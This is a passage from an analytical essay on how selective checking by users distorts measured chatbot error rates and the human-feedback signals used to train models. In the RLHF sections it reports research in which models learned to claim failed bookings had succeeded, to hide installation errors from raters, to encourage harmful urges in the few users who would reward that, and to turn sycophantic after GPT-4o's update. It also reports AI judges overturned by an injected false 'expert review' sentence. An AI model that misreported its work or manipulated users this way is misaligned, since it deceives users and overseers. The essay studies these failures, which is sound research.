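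The evidence that the display *caused* this covariance is weaker. People without an uncertainty display showed no significant difference between right and wrong answers, but a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. When the researchers compared the displays directly, the only significant difference was in how often participants used links.

Written explanations can also lead people to check less. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two pieces of evidence that people could click to open. Of the people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence for every claim. The share was 57% among those who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict and 55% among those who saw an explanation of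 its uncertainty. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict.

That experiment also shows how much convenience matters. Only three participants opened no evidence, whereas in earlier studies that supplied links to outside websites, people clicked them 10–28% of the time. Here the evidence was on the same page, and participants had five minutes for each claim and little else to do. A company could probably increase checking greatly by displaying the relevant passage beside a claim instead of a link. If it did this only for the claims least likely to be wrong, it would also lower its measured error rate.

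Polished output may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI classifier to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. People gave more direction at the start of those conversations than in the others, and were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points). But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

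One explanation is that people assume a finished-looking document needs no checking. Anthropic offers two others. Factual precision may matter less when somebody is designing a web page, and people may test a program by running it, which the conversation doesn't record. The data can't separate these explanations. If people do most of their testing elsewhere, a company that reads only the conversations will miscalculate both the share of answers that people check and the covariance.

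### Citations that few people open

A citation can make a claim look well supported even if nobody opens it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

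They also clicked ordinary search results less often, in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

This comparison doesn't show that summaries reduce clicking, because the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. Google displayed a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but 8% of searches with one or two. Someone who types a full question may want a short fact, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates, warns against drawing causal conclusions from them. A two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users provides stronger evidence. It found that the summaries substantially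 reduced clicks to other websites, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026).

When people check only a small share of claims, the error estimate depends heavily on which ones they check, because the formula divides the covariance by the share checked. Suppose a search engine makes 10,000 claims, 12% of them false, and users check 100. If checking were unrelated to falsehood, they would find about 12 false claims. If they find 22 instead, the measured error rate is 22%. The ten extra false claims are only 0.1% of all claims, but they raise the measured rate by ten percentage points.

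Clicks are only a rough measure of checking. People may open a source to read more, and they may check a claim without clicking on its citation. Pew's figures therefore show that people very rarely click on citations, but not how many of the summaries they verified.

In the 1,000-claim example, the system cited its safest claims, but real citations may be a poor guide to safety. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the statements. These figures aren't error rates, because a statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, but they do mean that the covariance could have either sign. If users mainly check cited claims and those are no safer than the rest, this preference won't bias the estimate.

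### Who checks, and what prompts them

Most people say they sometimes check chatbot answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified the answers, and 14 said they always did. The remaining 95% can include people who check half the answers and people who check one in a hundred, so the survey is compatible with Pew's finding that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits.

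Other surveys suggest that regular checking is uncommon. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. It also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. All of these figures depend on people's memory of their own habits and on how each survey defined checking.

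The most common way to check an answer in the American survey was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. When asked why they check, 59% said they wanted accurate information for themselves and 52% wanted to be sure before sharing it. About 39% said they checked when the subject was important or high-stakes.

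Stakes also came up in Ryser and colleagues' own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One participant trusted the answers completely when a mistake didn't matter but only "70-80%" when the information had to be correct. Checking more when the stakes are higher is a sensible use of limited time, but it can bias an estimated error rate even if the chatbot's wording doesn't affect what people check. If a chatbot makes fewer mistakes about medicine than about restaurants, and people check mostly its medical answers, they will underestimate how often it is wrong overall.

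Displayed confidence can also influence what people decide to check. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, and several described low confidence as a cue to do more research. One said a confidence rating could show "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, leaving nothing for the user to do. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate.

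Eight interviews can suggest how a display affects checking, but not how often it does. The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which labels, percentages and sources had small effects on how participants perceived a chatbot's answer. The experiment didn't measure checking. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, which is somewhat reassuring, but most chatbot users are never told the correct answer.

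### When checking depends mainly on the user

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large influence of presentation on which claims people check. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three correct and three incorrect answers. One group had a neutral chatbot, while the other had a warm one that used emojis, praised the question and offered to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on memory.

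Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 did so on none. The other 54, about a quarter, did so on only some. Neither the correctness of the answer nor the warmth of the chatbot predicted whether someone would consult a website. Trust in chatbots strongly predicted it, and people who trusted them more checked less. People were also somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

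Two features of the study limit what it can show about causes. Participants rated their trust after finishing the questions, so anyone who checked and found several mistakes may have reported less trust as a result. The study also varied only the warmth of the answers, which contained links in both groups. Citations and expressed confidence may influence checking more than a friendly tone does. The results don't contradict those of Villavicencio and colleagues, who varied how the AI's uncertainty appeared on the screen.

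In the browser records, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited came from links supplied by the chatbot, so counting only clicks on its citations would have missed nearly all of the checking.

If checking is mainly a personal habit, the system has less influence over which of its claims users test. The resulting error rate can still be misleading, because people with different habits ask different questions. The covariance in the identity has two parts:

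covariance(false, checked) = average covariance within each user + covariance between users' error rates and their checking rates.

The average in the first part gives more weight to users who receive more claims. This part is zero if each user checks without regard to whether a claim is false. The second part is zero only if people who check a lot receive false claims at the same rate, on average, as people who check little. Yazan and colleagues ensured this by having everyone answer the same questions and see the same number of errors, but a chatbot with millions of users has no such balance.

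Suppose cautious users and trusting users each receive 500 claims. Cautious users check 40% of theirs and trusting users check 2%, and no user's decision to check depends on whether the claim is false. As before, 120 of the 1,000 claims are false, but one group can receive more of them than the other.

| Who asks the harder questions | False claims, cautious users | False claims, trusting users | Measured error rate |
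|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 100 | 20 | 19% |
| Neither group | 60 | 60 | 12% |
| Trusting users | 20 | 100 | 5% |

If the company knows which group each user belongs to, it can correct this by averaging the two groups' error rates, as in the example of younger and older film subscribers. This gives 12% on average in all three rows. But the trusting users might never check anything, just as 63 of the 199 participants never consulted an ordinary website. Their claims would then have a propensity of zero, and no weighting could recover their error rate. A company could invite such users to review a few randomly chosen answers, though those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

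A chatbot could also affect the second part of the covariance over time. If a warm or confident manner persuades people to trust it, some may stop checking its answers altogether. A short experiment on six questions would be unlikely to detect this.

### Checking a claim and still getting it wrong

People can check a claim, find the evidence they need, and still accept the claim when it is false. The discussion so far has left this out by treating every check as correct. It is a separate problem from which claims get checked, because the system can influence the verdict without affecting whether anyone checks.

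*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges on five sets of tasks. Companies use these language models to decide whether another AI system has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, so they could check the other system's claims themselves. The researchers first recorded each judge's majority verdict from three attempts. They then added one false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

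That sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that were correct without it, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the work because the supposed expert had said some requirements were unmet.

Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts into three groups:

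- **Over-trust.** The judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge searched less than before and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.
- **Hallucination.** The judge invented evidence or an extra requirement to justify the new verdict.

Under-investigation affects checking, while over-trust affects only the verdict. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the overturned verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those from Claude Opus 4.7. Overturned verdicts from two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were split more evenly among the three categories. A panel of language models that included Opus 4.7 sorted the verdicts, so the exact shares are less certain than the number of overturned verdicts.

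The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to change a correct verdict when they took more steps to check, although harder tasks may have caused both the extra steps and the changes. When told to ignore any earlier review, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but the note also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%.

The study shows that the two influences can be separated. It doesn't show how strongly a chatbot's confidence affects a human checker, because the note came from a fictional expert rather than the system under review, and the judges weren't people. The experiments with people provide some evidence on that. In Yazan and colleagues' study, when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were roughly twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one in the researchers' model. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether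 participants consulted a website.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar separation between checking and agreement. Showing a score for each reasoning step reduced checking, but agreement did not detectably change. Shaded words increased agreement with no detectable change in checking. Each display had only 48 participants, so the study could have missed small effects in either case.

Selecting claims at random would not stop an uncertainty display from influencing verdicts. Suppose an auditor draws 100 claims, 12 of them false, and asks people to judge them. If they behave like the participants who saw no uncertainty display, they will reject 48% of the false claims and 17% of the true ones, giving a recorded error rate of about 21%. If they behave like those who saw shaded words, they will reject 43% of the false claims and 11% of the true ones, giving about 15%. The second figure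 is closer to the true 12%, even though these people catch fewer of the false claims, because the number of true claims they reject is closer to the number of false claims they miss.

An auditor who wants an accurate record needs a random sample of claims and checkers who aren't swayed by how the system presents them. One method is to show checkers only the claim, without the chatbot's confidence, tone or citations, and ask for a verdict before revealing the rest. Checkers also need enough knowledge and time to find the answer. In the medical experiment, one participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

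### Which links researchers have measured

The argument that a chatbot's presentation distorts its measured error rate has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Presentation changes how often people check | Measured in experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and, for written explanations, in the fact-checking experiment with 208 participants |
| People check false claims more often than true ones | Measured with one of Villavicencio and colleagues' displays; Yazan and colleagues found no such difference |
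| Presentation changes how closely checking follows falsehood | Limited evidence, from participants' use of links |
| Presentation changes verdicts | Measured in people and in AI judges |
| Users' checks give a real chatbot the wrong error rate | Inferred from the steps above and the identity |

The last step is a reasonable inference, because a rarely checked chatbot would get an accurate figure only if the covariance were almost exactly zero. But the size and direction of the error are unknown. Hedges could make a chatbot look worse than it is, citations could make it look better, and differences between users could outweigh both effects.

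A company could measure how the display of an answer affects what users check and conclude by randomly assigning them to different displays of the same answers. The Washington Post has run a trial with a similar structure. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in October and November 2024. Some saw ordinary search results, and others saw the results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. To study checking, researchers would also need to record which claims users verified, including on other websites, and what they concluded.

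They would then draw 1,000 claims at random and have experts judge them without seeing the display. If about 12% were false, this sample would give the true error rate to within about 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Comparing that rate with the error rate among the claims users checked would show how much users' choices distorted the result under each display. Comparing users' verdicts with the experts' on the same claims would show how much of the remaining error came from users who checked a claim and still misjudged it.

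## Assistants trained on the answers that people judge

Companies use people's judgments of a chatbot's answers both to estimate how good it is and to train its next version. Selective checking can therefore change how the chatbot behaves as well as how accurate it appears.

### From a rating to the next model

The usual training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has five steps, and the current model affects the evidence at each of them:

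1. The model answers people's questions. Nobody can rate an answer that it never gives.
2. Some people rate some of the answers. A user may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a paid rater may compare two answers. An answer that delights or annoys a user may be more likely to get a rating.
3. People base their ratings on what they can see. The answer is often their only evidence of what the model did, such as whether a search failed.
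4. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings so that it can score answers nobody has rated. Its scores are least reliable for kinds of answer that the current model rarely gave.
5. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The new model then writes the next answers, and the people who still use it ask the next questions.

Ratings are only part of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe.

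Ratings can go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted which of two answers paid annotators preferred in 73% of pairs from the latest batch it had trained on, but in only 57% of pairs from the next month's batch. For comparisons made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Changes in the chat model probably explain part of the drop, but users and topics may also have changed.

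### An error that nobody checks costs nothing

Suppose training penalizes a chatbot only for the errors that people detect, and every check gives the correct verdict. The average penalty per claim is then

share of claims that are false × chance that a false claim gets checked.

If 12% of claims are false and people check 20% of those, the penalty falls on 2.4% of all claims. That share would halve if only 6% of claims were false, but also if people checked only 10% of the false ones. The table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 claims.

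| | False claims | Chance of a check | Detected errors | Undetected errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 20% | 24 | 96 | 2.4% |
| Half as many errors | 60 | 20% | 12 | 48 | 1.2% |
| Half as many checks on errors | 120 | 10% | 12 | 108 | 1.2% |

Training depends only on the last column, so the two changes have the same effect on it. Users can't count their undetected errors, so they wouldn't notice that these fall to 48 in one case and rise to 108 in the other. The second change is feasible because the way a system presents an answer can affect how often people check it, as the experiments with chatbot answers showed.

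Inverse propensity weighting would distinguish the two cases. Each detected error would count five times if people check 20% of errors and ten times if they check 10%, which gives the correct totals of 60 and 120. But the developer would have to know the checking rates. A random audit avoids this problem. If auditors checked 20% of all claims, chosen at random, halving the errors would still halve the penalty, while discouraging users from checking would leave the penalty at 2.4%.

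The calculation describes what training rewards, not what a model intends. Training could favour leaving out links next to doubtful claims because answers without those links scored better, even if the model had no concept of being checked. Whether a model develops such a habit depends on how its answers vary and how much each variation improves the score. A model that could reason about its reviewers might also leave out the links deliberately. The scores would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

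### Systems that gain by shifting their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system does it. The table of errors and checks shows only that an incentive is present.

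Researchers studied systems that can do better by changing the data they receive. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could score higher by improving its predictions or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. The researchers built two very simple tests to find out when a learner changes its data instead of improving its predictions.

In one test, the learner guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it later. In the other test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and earns one point in the next. Both learners are meant to consider only the current round, so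 the first should guess zero and the second should never cooperate.

Ordinary training methods passed the tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own future rounds easier scored well and were copied, so large populations often failed, even though nobody had changed any individual learner's goal. Q-learning, a simple method, also failed the game in three of five runs without any population. It usually repeated its last move, so it credited its current cooperation with points that its previous cooperation had earned.

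In a simulated news service, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately but also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations have these effects, so it shows only that the training method can amplify them. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier changes. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

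Their result matters for chatbots because developers often train several candidate models and release the one that does best with users. This choice is also a selection step outside the training of any one model, and it could favour models that make their users easier to please, even if each model learned only from single answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the next case, users see only some of what the system does, though the system doesn't change them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while a rater reads its log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages.

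Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −5, because it is harder to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5 points.

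| | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on the rater's judgments would teach the assistant to hide errors. The rater would score showing errors higher only if the rater thought that more than 80% of blank logs were the result of hidden failures. A rater who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would value the second option correctly, at 0.5, so the problem arises only when the rater doesn't know this.

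Lang and colleagues prove a general result. Let *J* be the true average value of a way of behaving and *J*_obs its average value to the rater. By definition,

*J*_obs − *J* = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If training settles on behaviour with a higher *J*_obs than the best behaviour but a lower *J*, the left-hand side is larger than it would be for the best behaviour, so the rater must overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. The researchers call the first *deceptive inflation*. The second is *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to make its good work more visible, for example by producing a long log that nobody wants.

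The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed link between what happens and what the rater sees. It also leaves out systems that report the results of their own work directly to raters. Chatbots do this constantly, so the result is probably too optimistic for them.

In some small experiments, giving the training algorithm information about what the rater can see and what the rater believes produced the best behaviour in three of four cases, although the researchers attributed one of these results to luck. In the fourth case, the rater's choices were compatible with more than one set of preferences. The method also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which is much harder with millions of users than with one simulated rater.

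### Training on simulated thumbs

Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a similar problem in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, and at other times it tried to talk the user out of booking. This is similar to the hidden error message in Lang and colleagues' example, except that here the model also reported on its own work.

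In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as the urge to use drugs, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging these urges. After training, the model encouraged that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by descriptions of the users' character, even when these didn't call the users gullible.

Such targeting means that random audits need larger samples. If 2% of conversations are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who expects vulnerable users to be at risk should sample their conversations more heavily, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate, as the IRS does with high-income taxpayers.

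The obvious remedies only partly worked. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the filtered model no longer lied about successful bookings but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public safety tests.

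Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by asking the model to reason in a hidden scratchpad. The model usually justified harmful answers as good for the user and rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from this, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

They also tested the idea, raised by Krueger and colleagues among others, that manipulation gets worse when training rewards longer-term results. Training over up to ten conversation steps was unstable and didn't clearly increase harm compared with one or two steps. Short-term feedback was enough to produce the behaviour in the booking and therapy settings.

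All the users were simulated, and the simulation modelled how they would rate an answer but not whether they would rate it. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed within six months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

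The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including different uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

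Three kinds of test could have stopped the release. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

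The user trial was a weak safeguard because it resembled the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The model had been trained partly to earn approval, so it did well in a trial that tested for approval. The same thing happens when engineers test a recommender on a log that a similar recommender helped to produce. The expert testers, who applied a different standard, were the ones who noticed a problem.

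OpenAI's explanation of this case concerns the content of the ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This could happen even if every user rated every answer. Selective rating may have contributed, but the company gave no figures on who rated or which answers they chose to rate, so there is no evidence of how much.

Thumbs ratings alone can't show whether more people like flattery or whether those who like it are just more likely to rate it. Suppose 1,000 people get a frank answer and 1,000 get a flattering one, and 60% of each group like their answer. One in ten of the people who like the flattering answer leaves a rating, compared with one in 20 of everyone else. The frank answer gets 30 thumbs up and 20 down, or 60% approval, while the flattering one gets 60 up and 20 down, or 75%. The approval rates would be the same if 75% of people really liked the flattering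 answer and everybody rated. A company could separate the two explanations by asking a random sample of users for their opinion, provided that most of them reply.

In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account, published days later, also promised to:

- block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials look good
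- test for sycophancy before release
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing
- sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

Blocking releases is the most important change, because evidence from outside the ratings can then override them. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it can't help with errors they never discover. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

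### Which answers people rate

Other research examines the selection that OpenAI's accounts leave out. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model for which only 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were satisfactory. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The 83% should be treated with caution because it is a corrected estimate from an earlier publication on the same researchers' method.

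Their method sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations. They tested it on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and hiding most of them in a way that imitated selective feedback. Raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The best version of the method, which used rough outside knowledge of how often people respond, was off by 4 to 13 points. Versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

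The researchers suggest that a company can get the necessary information from its own feedback channel, which seems too optimistic. A company can easily calculate its ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, but that ratio depends on both the quality of the answers and people's willingness to rate. As with the film that 60% of subscribers like, ratings alone can't separate the two, so the company needs some evidence from people who wouldn't normally leave a rating.

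For training, the overall level of approval matters less than how the answers rank. If dissatisfied users were 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to rate every kind of answer, all approval rates would be too low, but better answers would still have higher rates. The ranking can change when selection differs between kinds of answer, as it did with the flattery.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that users' reactions, including thumbs-up ratings, were noisy even after extensive filtering. They say it is an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. Meta used its predictions of thumbs-up ratings only to help select training examples.

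Its main reward came instead from paid annotators, who compared answers that the company assigned to them, so users didn't choose what got rated. Meta also limited each chat character to 3% of the sampled conversations and made sure at least 10% came from the first turn, so that popular characters and long chats didn't dominate. But the annotators judged how engaging an answer was, so their ratings are weak evidence of its accuracy.

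Even this reward model failed once, on version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a randomized trial with users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta then began treating a large gap between the two models' win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. This is useful, but it works only if the two models make different errors.

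### Checking answers that the system rejects

One way to keep a reward model up to date is to collect new evidence on whatever it currently rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to train a model that proposes improvements to language models. A predictor estimates the gain from each proposal, and training favours proposals with high estimates, including some that the predictor's records cover poorly. The predicted gains can then rise even if the real gains do not. To limit this, the system periodically runs highly rated proposals and adds the results to the predictor's records.

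This corrects proposals that the predictor overrates. If it wrongly rates a good proposal as poor, nobody runs it and the mistake stays.

In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (October 2026), Wang, Qu and colleagues examine that second problem. They propose a low-compute predictor, or gate, that decides which tasks a compute-intensive AI system should carry out. During training, for example, a model may attempt each mathematics problem several times. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them under some common training methods, so a gate that skips such problems can save a lot of computing.

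The gate learns from the results of the tasks it lets through. As the researchers put it, the gate "censors its own training data". Its records contain each kind of task in proportion to

how common the task is × the gate's chance of running it.

A task that scores below the gate's threshold is never run, so its propensity is zero, like a rejected loan applicant's. Making the gate choose more randomly among the tasks it approves doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues instead recommend running some of the rejected tasks, at a known rate that doesn't depend on the gate's scores. Inverse propensity weighting can then give an unbiased estimate of the gate's errors over all tasks.

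They leave open how large the audit should be. Suppose a gate runs 100 of 1,000 problems, and 45 of the 900 it skips would have been useful. Auditing 2% of the skipped problems takes about 18 extra runs. The estimated number of useful ones would average 45, but with a standard deviation of about 47, so one audit would be of little use. Auditing 20% would cut the standard deviation to about 13, but it would take 180 extra runs, more than the gate approved. If nothing changed, small audits could be combined over time, with fewer extra runs in each. But the model improves as it trains, so a problem that was hopeless in an early audit may have become useful by the time there are enough results to judge.

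The same approach could work for ratings. A company could pay people to judge a random sample of the answers its reward model scores poorly, including answers that users never saw. Without such a sample, the company would rarely discover frank answers that the model had scored too low, although it would still learn about flattering answers scored too high.

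## AI-written mathematics: checking more than people can read

A chatbot user can rate an answer in seconds, but an expert may need weeks to check a research proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematical problems. One manuscript is 199 pages long. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

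### Who decided what to examine

OpenAI made the first choices about which problems to give the model and which results to publish. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. That figure measures the model's ability to get results, not the share of published proofs that are correct. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, and the number of attempts answers only part of that objection.

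The company also decided which proofs to release with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on formalization expert Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. The counts probably differ because some of the code covers only part of a paper.

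Readers then chose which papers to read, many of them apparently by fame or personal interest. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) opens with a mathematician's reaction to the proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a major result about the distribution of prime numbers. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers to improve the write-ups and asked reviewers which subjects they could cover. These examples don't show what share of the papers anybody has read closely.

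The model may have influenced these choices without anybody intending it, because it wrote the manuscripts and a confusing manuscript discourages readers. There is no evidence that it wrote unclearly to avoid scrutiny, but the effect on readers would be the same if it had.

### Three withdrawals without a denominator

After a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, but the rate among papers that experts had closely examined depends on how many they examined. It would be 10% if they had examined 30 by then, and 1% if they had examined 300. Even that rate wouldn't apply to the other papers unless the experts' choice of papers was unrelated to which ones were wrong. The same limit applies to the chatbot claims that users check.

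The three withdrawals also came from the discovery of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Other papers in the release depend on each other too. For example, the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other new results from the release. Someone who finds an error in a widely used result will quickly find several affected papers, so a raw count of withdrawals is hard to interpret.

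None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI cautions in its own notes that some results without such code may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The withdrawals are therefore evidence about roughly 400 papers at most, and the evidence is weak.

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an update to one outdated citation. Human mathematicians make small mistakes too. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. In the calculations below, a *serious error* is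 one that leaves a paper's main theorem unproved and can't be fixed with a short correction.

### A computer that checks every step

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If one step in 100 fails, Lean rejects the whole proof. Every step is certain to be checked (a propensity of 1), so an author gains nothing by making the steps most likely to be checked look good.

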